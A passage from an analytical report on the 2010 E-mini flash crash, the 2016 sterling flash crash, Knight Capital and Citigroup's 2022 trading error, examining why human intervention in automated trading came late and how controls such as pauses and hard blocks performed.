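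Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or offered to trade less, and a significant number left the market entirely. Others went back to trading by hand, but with volume up almost tenfold, they could follow only some of their usual securities. These choices protected the individual firms but together left many shares with almost no buyers.

Sell orders kept coming. Many were private investors' stop-loss orders, which the fall in prices had triggered. The firms that usually trade against private investors' orders also began sending most or all of those orders to the exchanges, where buyers were disappearing.

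When no genuine buyer was left, an order to sell at any price could still trade against a "stub quote", a price that a market maker posted but never expected anyone to accept. Some market makers had to show both a buying and a selling price at all times, even after they had withdrawn from active trading. They met this obligation with prices far from the market, such as one cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. The computers matching the orders had no rule against trading at those prices. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin cite Accenture, a consulting company, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

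About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, and over 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and many of these trades were for private investors. Many of the securities were exchange-traded funds like SPY. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) reports that price moves were more extreme where trading was more fragmented (split between many venues). This makes sense because an order sent to one venue may find few buyers there even if others are waiting elsewhere.

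Firms returned once they had checked their data and systems, and by about 3:00 most securities were trading at normal prices again. After the close, the exchanges met with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, and agreed to cancel all trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor whose $40 share had sold for one cent got the share back. An investor who had sold at $16.50, about 59% below $40, lost $23.50 a share because the trade stood. The market as a whole had recovered within half an hour, but whether an individual investor recovered depended on a cutoff that the exchanges set after trading was over. CME Group was among those who then called for uniform standards set in advance.

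The E-mini never came near the 60% threshold, so the fund company could not get its contracts back in this way. For investors in shares, the recovery window stayed open until the evening if their trade price had met the threshold. Otherwise, it closed at the moment of the trade.

### What caused the crash, and who could have stopped it

The CFTC and SEC published a preliminary report on 18 May and their findings almost five months after the crash, according to the dates on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Economists have continued to dispute the cause. The answer matters for correction because who might have stepped in, and when, depends on the explanation.

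According to the official account, a large automatic sale, made without regard to price, drove the market down when traders were nervous and buyers were few, and other programs' reactions made the fall worse. CME Group objected that the sale was too small to explain the fall. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume in the E-mini. The seller made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and it did more than half of its selling while the price was rising.

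These figures fit the official account better than CME Group argued. The program's share of all sales was low partly because high-frequency traders were repeatedly reselling the same contracts, which inflated the total. The program's rule may also have lowered its share, because it followed the previous minute's volume and so lagged whenever volume was growing. In the invented example with 12 trades per contract, the program makes between 4% and 7% of the sales in the first three minutes, although its target is 9%.

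A better comparison leaves out traders who were only passing contracts on. Kirilenko and colleagues identified "fundamental" sellers and buyers, accounts that sold much more than they bought over the day, or the reverse. From 2:32 to 2:45, the fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were more than 40% of that selling and exceeded the 30,000-contract gap between selling and buying (calculated from these figures). This does not prove that prices would have held without the program, because some buyers came only after the price had dropped, and other sellers accounted for some 45,000 contracts.

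The second half of the sale is harder to explain with a simple version of the official account. The program sold almost three times as fast after the low, yet prices rose. Fundamental buyers bought more than 110,000 contracts in those 23 minutes, over twice as many as during the fall and enough to absorb everything the program sold. So the program's speed cannot have been decisive by itself, and its effect depended on how many fundamental buyers were in the market.

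If the official account is broadly right, the fund company was in the best position to intervene. Before 2:32 it could have set a price limit or a slower pace without time pressure. After that, it knew how much remained to be sold, and CME Group points out that other traders did not. If the first usable sign was the steep fall that began at 2:41, the company had about four and a half minutes to stop the program before the low. But the company was selling because it feared that prices would fall, so its staff could easily have read the fall as proof that they were right to sell. There is no public record of what they saw or discussed during those minutes.

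Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. They measured how these traders' holdings changed with the price, second by second, over the three days before it, and then tested whether that relationship shifted as prices fell on 6 May. It did not shift for the 16 high-frequency accounts, which bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell all week, including during the crash. It did change for the slower market makers. They usually bought when the price was falling, and they kept what they had bought in the early minutes of the crash until after the pause.

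The 2011 version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders "could have neither caused nor prevented" the fall without dramatically changing their strategies, because they rarely held more than 3,000 contracts. Their selling nevertheless appeared to have made it worse. The version published in 2017 is more cautious, noting that their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with further large price falls but that the statistics do not show which caused which. The data also cover only completed trades, so they do not show when a trader withdrew waiting orders.

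This finding is awkward for anyone who hopes that supervisors will catch such failures. Someone closely watching a high-frequency firm's program at 2:44 would have found no error to correct. Its holdings were within their normal limits, it was trading as usual, and it was probably not in any trouble. The firm could have told the program to buy and hold far more contracts than usual, but only by risking its own money against a seller of unknown size. Switching the program off would have removed its buying as well as its selling. On this account, changing the outcome required a market-wide rule, and only the exchange was in a position to impose one on E-mini trading. The exchange had already done so with the five-second pause.

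Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down, so the fund company could sell only to buyers in the futures market. According to Yueshen, at one point the lowest offer for the E-mini was more than 1% below the highest bid for SPY. That works out to a profit of more than $500 per contract, before costs, for anyone who could in principle trade in both markets, and the gap lasted because too few people made the trade. In the official account, by contrast, arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares. Both accounts can be true at different moments. The regulators thought that by 2:45 the arbitrageurs were either unable or unwilling to buy enough.

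Of these explanations, Menkveld and Yueshen's gives the most hope for human intervention, because it offers an earlier warning. Yueshen reports that prices in different venues had drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. He suggests that a measure of the gaps might warn investors three to ten minutes ahead, which would have been between 2:31 and 2:38, counting back from 2:41. That is long enough for a fund company to slow down a sale. But a warning sign that researchers find after one crash may also appear on many days without one, and then people would learn to ignore it, as Knight's staff ignored their e-mails. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". An exchange would also have needed data from its competitors to see the gaps.

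The last explanation involves deliberate deception. In April 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing". A spoofer places large orders without intending to trade, to make others believe many people want to sell, and cancels them before anyone can accept them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Spoofing* (2016), the authorities accused him of making $40 million this way over five years, including on 6 May 2010. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and agreed to a settlement that included more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban (CFTC, 2016). Because he pleaded guilty, the government's claim that his spoofing contributed to the crash was not tested at trial.

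Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested that theory against every order in the E-mini's public order book, millisecond by millisecond. They found a growing surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, consistent with Sarao's spoofing, but only at prices well away from the current one. Across a range of days, the relationship between such distant surpluses and later price changes was close to zero. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the official account from 2010 fits the data. Experts for the government had found significant effects. The three researchers also concede that nobody could now disprove that some trading programs were looking for surpluses deep in the book and left the market because of them, since the designs of those programs are secret.

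I find their argument more convincing than the government's, mainly because the official account can explain the crash without Sarao.

If the government was nevertheless right, the exchange could have intervened by suspending his account, because it could see, unlike the public, which orders came from the same trader. But it would have had to recognise the pattern by 6 May 2010. The CFTC's announcement refers to spoof orders as late as 17 April 2015, four days before his arrest and almost five years after the crash.

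## The sterling flash crash of 2016 and a market with no common halt

In 2010, one rule could stop all E-mini trading for five seconds because it took place on a single exchange. The pound trades in dozens of places at once, and nobody had the power to stop trading in all of them. On 7 October 2016, just after midnight in London, it lost almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. The Chicago futures exchange paused trading, but it normally handled only 5 to 10% of sterling trading, and the price kept falling elsewhere.

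### Dozens of venues and no operator

Most currency trading is "over the counter" (OTC): two parties, such as a bank and a company, agree on a price directly. In the spot market, they exchange the currencies at once. According to the BIS, currencies trade around the clock for five and a half days a week, on some 60 or 70 electronic platforms with different rules and costs. Nobody keeps a single record of all trades. To reconstruct the crash, the BIS relied mainly on data from the Chicago futures exchange and Thomson Reuters Matching, a spot platform of similar size where dealers trade with one another.

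No rule required spot platforms to have trading pauses. Thomson Reuters Matching and its main rival, EBS, checked orders before executing them, but neither could halt the market automatically. The only pauses came from individual market makers, whose programs stopped quoting at limits each firm had set. These pauses began and ended at different times.

The order books also made the market look deeper than it was. A market maker who wants to buy £10 million might show that order on five platforms, planning to cancel the other four as soon as one of them trades. The screens then show buyers for £50 million, but only £10 million is available. Traders call this a "liquidity mirage". A single large sale can therefore make buy orders disappear from several platforms at once.

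The hour made the crash worse. Trading in the pound is heaviest between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. in London, and parts of Asia, including China, also had public holidays that night. The BIS report estimates how much the gap between buying and selling prices widens when the price swings. When the price moved 10 pips (a tenth of a cent) within a minute, the gap widened by about 0.3 pips by day and 2.0 pips at night. The estimate covers only four days and has a wide margin of error, but it fits the general finding that the market was more fragile at that hour.

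### Thirty-eight seconds to the low

The table follows the pound's price on the Thomson Reuters platform and the events on the futures exchange. Times are London time.

| Time | Dollars per pound | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.2600 | Heavy selling begins |
| 00:07:11 | 1.2494 | About £252 million has traded in eight seconds |
| 00:07:15 | 1.24 | The futures exchange pauses for ten seconds |
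| 00:07:29 | | The futures price hits its daily lower limit of 1.2217 |
| 00:07:34 | 1.20 | Buy orders run out on several spot platforms |
| 00:07:41 | 1.1491 | The low |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | 1.20 to 1.22 | The spot price swings widely |
| 00:09:29 | | The futures exchange halts for two minutes |
| 00:11:29 | | Futures trading reopens with a lower limit |
| 00:11:57 | | The futures exchange pauses for another ten seconds |
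| About 00:20 | About 1.23 | The price settles 2.2% below its starting level |

Trading in the first seconds of the crash was fast but orderly. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), an article by Bank of England staff, reports that buy and sell orders near the current price on the Thomson Reuters platform totalled about £60 million in the minute before the crash. About four times as much, £252 million, traded between 00:07:03 and 00:07:11, so new buyers must have kept arriving. The gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed until 00:07:14.

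The price fell two cents in the first 12 seconds and another nine in the next 26, about twice as fast, and more than four fifths of the drop came after the futures pause began (author's arithmetic). Noss and colleagues found almost no buy orders on the platform from about 00:07:17, and large gaps between the prices of successive trades. Anyone who had to sell in those seconds got whatever price the few remaining buyers offered.

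By 00:08, at most 19 seconds after the low, the pound was back above $1.20, but the market took longer to recover. Buy orders dried up again shortly after 00:09, and the pound reached its lowest point against the euro at 00:09:49, two minutes after its low against the dollar. The cost of trading £5 million remained erratic until nearly 00:20.

Besides its ten-second pause, the futures exchange had a daily price limit, which banned trades below $1.2217 but left the market open. From 00:08 to 00:09 the pound traded between $1.20 and $1.22 on the spot market, so few traders had a reason to pay $1.2217 for a futures contract. After two minutes the price was still at the limit, so under its rules the exchange halted trading for two minutes and then lowered the limit. Futures traded without restriction for only about 32 of the 292 seconds between 00:07:15 and the end of the last pause at 00:12:07.

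### Why some sellers had no choice

Much of the selling may not have been based on any view of the pound's value. The BIS considered options hedging the most important source of such sales.

An option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a dealer has sold a customer the right to sell the dealer £100 million at $1.24. If the pound drops to $1.20, the customer will use this right, and the dealer will pay four cents more than the market price for each pound. The dealer does not want to bet on the exchange rate, so it sells pounds in advance, which earns money when the pound falls.

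The amount it has to sell depends on how much it would lose if the pound fell by another cent:

pounds to have sold = loss from a one-cent fall ÷ $0.01

While the pound is at $1.26, the customer may never use the option, and a one-cent fall might cost the dealer $300,000. The dealer could offset that loss by selling £30 million. As the pound falls, the customer becomes more likely to use the option, so each further cent costs the dealer more. The losses in this table are invented.

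| Dollars per pound | Dealer's loss from a further one-cent fall | Pounds the dealer must have sold | New sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | $300,000 | £30 million | |
| 1.24 | $500,000 | £50 million | £20 million |
| 1.22 | $700,000 | £70 million | £20 million |
| 1.20 | $850,000 | £85 million | £15 million |

The dealer sells £55 million as the price falls to keep its risk unchanged. Its sales also push the price towards the next row of the table, where the dealer has to sell again. Some dealers leave this to a program that ignores how many buyers there are. When the price rises, the dealer buys pounds back under the same rule, so some of the buying after the low may also have been automatic.

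Barrier options can force a dealer to sell a large amount at once. These options come into existence ("knock-in") or disappear ("knock-out") when the price touches a set level. Suppose a customer has the right to buy pounds at $1.28 but loses it if the pound touches $1.24. The dealer holds £10 million in case the customer uses that right. When the price reaches $1.24, the dealer no longer needs the £10 million and sells it into a falling market. Dealers were thought to hold large positions in barrier options that night.

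The same contracts caused trouble afterwards because their value depends on how low the price went. The low was $1.1491 on Thomson Reuters, and some platforms reported even lower trades. Gulf News' *Probe on pound flash crash focusing on Citigroup Japan, FT says* cites Bloomberg data in which the pound fell by at most 6.1%, to roughly $1.18. The pound would therefore have hit a barrier at $1.16 in the Thomson Reuters data but not in the Bloomberg data. Market participants told the BIS that they had not felt able to agree on a low among themselves for fear of breaking competition or conduct rules.

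Stop-loss orders added to the selling, though probably less than options did. Retail brokers also closed customers' positions automatically when losses had used up the deposit (margin) backing them. Some firms told the BIS that they now carried out stop-loss orders with less regard for market conditions, because they were either less confident about using their own judgement or believed that the rules on getting customers the best price did not allow it.

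The BIS used data from the 12 banks most active in sterling to estimate how much selling a falling pound could have triggered. Options hedging and customer orders between the starting price and the low came to at most about £3.5 billion. That is up to about 1.75 times the volume on the two best-documented venues, Thomson Reuters and the futures exchange, which together traded just over £2 billion from 00:05 to 00:15.

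That comparison is only rough. The £2 billion leaves out trading on other platforms and in private deals. Some of the £3.5 billion never reached the market, since dealers could choose to wait, but the estimate also leaves out brokers for private investors, whose automatic sales would raise the total. The prices are more informative than the totals. Potential selling was heaviest as the pound fell through $1.24, where the market stopped working properly, and it levelled off at about the prices where the fall ended. The BIS suggests that the market may have steadied partly because this pressure eased. If so, the fall slowed partly because there was less left to sell, without anyone correcting it.

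### Why the buyers left

Forced selling cannot explain the whole fall. Noss and colleagues used a model fitted to earlier movements of the pound to estimate how much the selling visible on the Thomson Reuters platform would normally lower the price. They estimated a fall of between 1.03% and 2.87%. The 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds was within that range, but the full fall was more than three times the upper figure. The rest must have come from something the model leaves out, most plausibly the shortage of buyers.

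Some market makers, including large banks, specialised trading firms and brokers for private investors, withdrew because their programs had reached preset limits, not because their systems had failed. Neither banks nor the main platforms reported any technical problems. Other market makers kept quoting throughout at wider spreads. The BIS reports that the halts lasted between two and 30 minutes. Some programs restarted on their own once conditions had settled, but many needed a manager to override the block.

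Even the shortest of these halts was three times as long as the fall. A firm that withdrew at the first sign of trouble, at 00:07:03, would have returned no earlier than 00:09:03, when the pound had been above $1.20 for a minute. The first part of the rebound must therefore have come from firms that stayed or from new buyers.

People also hesitated. Staff working outside London hours were often less experienced in trading sterling, with lower risk limits, less appetite for risk and perhaps less knowledge of which algorithms suited such a market. Some traders held back because they worried that trading so far from recent prices would break conduct rules. Many institutions told the BIS they were content to have stayed out, although they could have bought pounds very cheaply. This is reasonable for a single firm, because a trader who buys at $1.18 without knowing why the pound is falling can't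 be sure it won't be at $1.10 a minute later.

Preparation had helped the market through an earlier shock. In the speech *Market Functioning*, Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, recalls that the pound fell by a record 11% against the dollar in the two trading days after the UK voted to leave the European Union in June 2016. Trading remained orderly. Dealers had known the date for months and had cut their positions, adjusted their algorithms and decided how to trade in various scenarios. In October they had no date to prepare for, and Salmon notes that the fall had no clear trigger. In June traders knew why the pound was falling, so they did not have to wonder whether somebody else knew something they didn't.

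### Did the futures pause make the fall worse?

Some market makers used the futures price as a guide for their own quotes and used futures to pass on risk. Suppose a market maker buys £5 million at $1.23. Normally it can sell £5 million of futures straight away, so it will not lose money if the pound keeps falling. If the futures exchange has paused, the firm must keep the pounds and bear any further loss. It may respond by offering a much lower price or by not buying at all. The futures pause, which was meant to calm trading, could therefore have removed buyers from the spot market.

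The timing fits this explanation, because the gap between buying and selling prices on the spot market widened sharply at 00:07:15, the second the pause began. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017), the working paper behind the later article, notes that the fall after the first seconds was larger than the observed selling can explain. It suggests this might support the idea that the pause amplified the fall.

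But the pause was triggered by a very fast price move, which is enough to make market makers withdraw. The pound also reached $1.24 at that moment, the level where options hedging was likely to be heaviest. The pause, the fast move and the hedging all came within about a second of each other as possible causes, and the BIS concluded that it could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the price moves before it.

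The longer halt is a further reason for doubt. According to Noss and colleagues, orders began to return to the spot market from around 00:09:30, just as the futures exchange was starting its two-minute halt. If closing the futures market always drove buyers away, the order book should have thinned again then. This is weak evidence, because futures had already been stuck at their limit for two minutes and market makers may have adapted to trading without them. It does suggest that the spot market could recover while the futures market was shut. The pause probably made the fall somewhat worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

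### Dealers in the market for forward contracts

The BIS had mostly anonymous data, so it could say little about who withdrew. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had reports on OTC derivative trades that named both parties. Most of these trades were forwards, which are private agreements to exchange currencies at a set price on a later date. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018), published by the FCA, used these reports to compare the 21 minutes from 00:07 with the five working days on either side.

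The value of dealers' trades fell by 99%, but the number fell by only 9% for purchases and 22% for sales, so dealers were still trading, though in small amounts. Customers' costs also rose, as the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for pounds widened from 0.54 to 32.11 hundredths of a percent, or from £54 to about £3,200 on £1 million.

A dealer who buys pounds from a customer usually passes the risk on to other dealers. Trades between dealers normally made up 61% of the market by value, but only 2% during the crash. Dealers could then offset only about 31% of what they traded with customers and had to carry the rest. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this is why dealers pulled back and would buy only at a steep discount. They tested a rival explanation, that dealers left because they feared trading with better-informed customers, and found no support for it. Their estimates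 suggest that dealers were the best-informed group during the crash, but the margin of error around the dealers' figure is wide enough to include zero, so the test is weak evidence against the rival explanation.

The 99% figure also needs care, because the study defines "normal" as the average over whole days. The crash happened around midnight, when dealers trade far less than at noon, so part of the drop must reflect the hour. The study does not compare the crash with the same 21 minutes on other nights, which would have shown how much of the drop the crash caused.

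Other financial firms, such as hedge funds and asset managers, took part in 98% of trading by value during the crash, up from 35%. Their trading fell by more than half, and only about £1 billion changed hands in the 21 minutes, so their higher share is not evidence of a rescue. They bought mostly from companies and private individuals, who were selling pounds either for protection or to bet on a further fall.

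When dealers in forwards withdrew, the spot market was also affected, because dealers in each market rely on the other for prices and to offset their risk. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), a summary of the study, estimates that this feedback made trading conditions in the spot market 12% worse than they would otherwise have been. That effect is modest for a crash in which buy orders at times vanished altogether, which suggests that most of the damage arose within the spot market.

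### What started the selling

No investigation has established who or what began the selling at 00:07:03. The Financial Times article that many people first blamed appeared online at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the slide began. It reported that the French president, François Hollande, had demanded tough negotiations over the UK's departure from the European Union. He had made the remarks at a well-attended event that evening, and other news sites had already carried them. Citigroup, the largest currency dealer, also pointed to a "news event" just after midnight in a statement that MarketPulse reported. The BIS concluded that the story could at most have added slightly to the fall.

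The BIS also considered a "fat finger" error, in which somebody types in a much larger order than intended, and a deliberate attempt to push the price down while few people were trading. Market participants suggested both, as well as selling by private investors in Asia, but offered no definitive evidence, and the BIS could not rule out an error or manipulation. The Thomson Reuters data would not necessarily have shown a mistaken order entered on another platform. The lack of evidence for manipulation is even less informative, because the BIS report deliberately left questions of conduct aside.

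A Citigroup trader in Tokyo may have made the fall worse. *Citi trader exacerbated October sterling 'flash crash'*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, cites unnamed bankers and officials who said the trader had placed several sell orders while the pound was already slumping. One source said the trader had "panicked". Citigroup replied that it had "managed the situation appropriately" and that its controls had worked throughout. The account fits the BIS report's finding that certain firms' share of trading rose significantly as others withdrew, so that individual decisions could move the price a great deal. However, the BIS did not name those firms, and the sources did not claim that Citigroup's traders had started the fall.

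The same report says that the Bank of England's investigation focused on a single incident, whereas the BIS, relying largely on the Bank's analysis, blamed a combination of factors. Both accounts could be right if one trader's orders deepened a fall that had already begun for other reasons. Salmon said in his speech that being able to describe the crash did not explain "why it happened on 7 October". In June 2018, 20 months after the crash, the FCA wrote that there was still no precise answer, even after its own analysis.

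## Why people stepped in late

Nobody knows who started the selling in the 2016 crash of the pound, but the course of the crash is known to the second, and the records for 2010 and 2012 are nearly as precise. The table gives the times of the same steps in all three failures, in New York time for 2010 and 2012 and London time for 2016.

| | E-mini, 6 May 2010 | Knight, 1 August 2012 | Pound, 7 October 2016 |
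|---|---|---|---|
| First usable sign | 2:41 p.m., the steep fall begins | 8:01 a.m., first warning e-mail | 00:07:03, heavy selling begins |
| Start of harm | 2:41 p.m. | 9:30 a.m., the market opens | 00:07:03 |
| Worst point | 2:45:28 p.m. | About 10:15 a.m. | 00:07:41 |
| What stopped it | An automatic five-second pause, then new buyers | Knight's router stopped sending orders | No single measure; forced selling eased and buyers returned |
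| People back in control | About 3:00 p.m., when most shares traded normally again | That evening, when a bank reportedly took over the positions | About 00:20, when the price settled |
| First sign to worst point | 4 minutes 28 seconds | 2 hours 14 minutes | 38 seconds |

Several entries involve judgement. The worst point is the lowest price for the E-mini and the pound, but for Knight it is the moment when its unwanted positions were largest. The first sign in 2010 is the most doubtful entry, because the fund company that was selling had no obvious reason to think a falling price meant a fault in its own program.

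People may have stepped in late because trading programs act faster than people can respond, or because they had enough time but lacked the controls or authority to act. Knight had about 210 times as long between the first sign and the worst point as traders had in the pound's flash crash. Knight is also the only one of the three cases where switching off a single system ended the harm.

### Programs faster than people

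In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched millisecond records of share prices on several exchanges from 2006 to 2011 for moves too short for anyone to interrupt. They defined a crash as at least ten falls without a rise between them, totalling more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern with rises instead of falls. They found 18,520 such events, or at least 12 per trading day across all the shares (author's calculation). Very short events were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000.

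According to the paper, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities the fastest anyone can notice a signal and physically react is about one second. The two events that the paper illustrates each lasted 25 milliseconds, or one fortieth of a second.

Johnson and colleagues also looked for evidence that the market behaves differently when people are too slow to take part. The sizes of events longer than a second fitted a power law, a pattern in which larger events become rarer in a regular way. The fit broke down when they included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

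Their model offers a reason why the machine-only market would be more violent. Each trader in it picks whichever of its strategies has worked best lately, based on the last few price moves. If traders look back over m moves, the model has 2^(m+1) different strategies. What matters is the number of strategies per trader:

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ number of traders

Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and many programs use the same strategy. With 1,000 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, or about 62 traders for each, and traders who share a strategy tend to buy or sell together. For this case, the paper's formulas give a typical price swing of at least 144 in the model's units. With m = 12, there are 8,192 strategies and the typical swing is about 30 (author's calculation).

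The evidence for the model is weaker than the evidence for the events. The data did not identify the traders, so the researchers could not check whether programs were crowding into the same strategies. They accept that there may be other explanations, and that telling them apart may require data that identifies traders. For instance, a person could have entered one large order to sell at any price, which could push a share down through ten price levels within milliseconds if few buyers were waiting. The reaction times come from chess and everyday tasks, not from tests of traders.

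In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) later compared such events in the US share market over different years. They found that liquidity plays the dominant role in how the events arise, which points to a shortage of waiting orders, but they still hold that very fast trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene. The two papers agree about human reaction times but emphasise different causes.

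All three of the big failures lasted far longer than these events. The pound fell for 25 times as long as the 1.5-second limit, and Knight's unwanted trading lasted 1,800 times as long. In each case a person could have pressed a button before the worst point, but that is the last and shortest part of correction time. During the pound's 38 seconds, somebody would have had to notice the fall, judge whether it was a fault or news, and find a person allowed to act, at midnight and with no switch for the whole market. The speed explanation therefore fits the pound if the crash is compared with how quickly organisations respond rather than with human reflexes. It also fits the last second of the E-mini's fall, when the price dropped six points.

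### Time without the means to use it

The speed of automated trading does not explain well why Knight's staff stepped in late. They had warnings for 89 minutes before the market opened, and could then see the positions growing for 45 minutes. Knight lacked a limit that blocked orders automatically and a rule for when to disconnect.

Speed did matter once trading began, because even a prompt response would have come after some of the damage. By a rough estimate, stopping at 9:35, five minutes in, would have limited the loss to about $50 million, or roughly a tenth of the eventual total. The rest built up after the exchange had reportedly telephoned.

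In the 2010 flash crash, the fund company had enough time to cancel its order after the steep fall began, but its program was not malfunctioning, so its staff had no fault to notice. US exchanges already had circuit breakers that could halt trading on all share venues and the futures markets, but the fall was not large enough to activate them. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reproduces the regulators' summary, notes that none of them triggered on 6 May.

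The pound's fall fits both explanations. It happened too quickly for people to confer, and even with more time, nobody would have had the authority to stop trading everywhere.

### A typing error at Citigroup in 2022

An error at Citigroup's London broker is a useful further test because the trader who caused it could also cancel it. Two regulators published detailed findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

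On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a set of orders in many shares at once. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the total on the screen before continuing. A price feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used a price of −1, and the total appeared as −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value.

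At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The full list was 40 screenfuls long. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA traced what happened to the orders.

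| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Started trading, then suspended automatically | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading program, which was meant to spread the sale over the rest of the day, started at 8:56:40. Within five minutes an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk system, saw a large and fast-growing position in the wrong direction, and went back to find the mistake. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, and the bank lost $48 million.

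The correction therefore took nearly 14 minutes. The trader needed more than ten to notice the problem and about three and a half to find the error and cancel. The trader had the authority and the switch to intervene, and the market had fallen sharply at least five minutes before he or she looked at the right screen, so the programs' speed did not prevent an earlier response.

The desk that normally monitored such orders was short of staff because of planned leave and had handed its duties to another desk at 8:48. Within six seconds of the start, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and it passed none of them on. Its staff saw the market fall and were answering clients' questions about it. They phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, but did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own bank. A senior manager told them after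 the trader had cancelled the order.

A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the first desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The second explanation fits this case well. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. The mistaken basket was 111 times as large. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup installed one there on 13 May, 11 days after the error. Another control suspended an order once the share's price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

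The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. The PRA regarded the failings as more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

Citigroup's automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the mistaken basket by value, and the bank sold about 0.3% of it (author's calculation). Knight had no comparable control on its router.

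### Stopping a system and understanding it

A person can stop a program without knowing what is wrong with it, then diagnose the problem once the damage is no longer growing. To stop it, they need permission, have to know which switch to use, and must accept that the stop may turn out to have been unnecessary.

The cost of a false alarm explains much of the hesitation. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, d the minutes needed for a diagnosis, r the loss per minute if the alarm is real, and c the cost of a needless stop. Leaving aside the chance that stopping does harm of its own, it is cheaper to stop first if:

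p × d × r > (1 − p) × c

Suppose a needless stop costs a broker $200,000 in lost business and diagnosing a possible fault takes five minutes. If a real fault loses $10 million a minute, roughly Knight's average, stopping before the diagnosis is cheaper whenever the probability of a real fault is above about 0.4%, so the firm should accept around 250 false alarms for each real one. If a real fault loses only $1,000 a minute, stopping first is cheaper only when that probability is above about 98%.

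Most software faults presumably cost relatively little, so technical staff learn from daily experience to find the cause before interrupting the business. That habit is sensible until a rare fault loses millions a minute, and such a fault may at first look like any other. Staff also do not know in advance how long the diagnosis will take. Someone who expects to find the bug in two minutes will keep the system running, and may make the same estimate again after ten.

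The technician who can disconnect a broker from the market also faces different consequences than the firm does. If the disconnection was unnecessary, everybody can see the lost business and who caused it, but if it prevented a disaster, nobody can prove how large the loss would have been. A standing rule moves responsibility for the decision from the technician to whoever wrote the rule.

Staff sometimes diagnose a fault before stopping anything because they don't know what to stop. Knight's account for surplus trades did not show which system had produced them, so the safe choice was to disconnect everything, even though the firm handled about a tenth of US share trading.

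Repairing a running system is riskier than stopping it, because a repair helps only if the diagnosis is right. Knight's staff made the fault worse by removing the new code from the healthy servers. The PRA describes a smaller example at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. The monitoring desk quickly split the rejected purchase in two and sent the first part again, but it noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction had ended. The purchase went through alone and pushed the price up, and when the price fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

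Stopping can also harm other people. In 2010, many trading firms' programs halted at preset limits, as Knight's should have. This protected the firms but removed buyers from a falling market. Some market makers' programs did the same in 2016, and many could restart only with a manager's approval. Stopping a program that is sending unwanted orders ends the damage, but stopping a market maker's program that is working properly can add to everyone else's losses.

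### What happened to prices after automatic pauses

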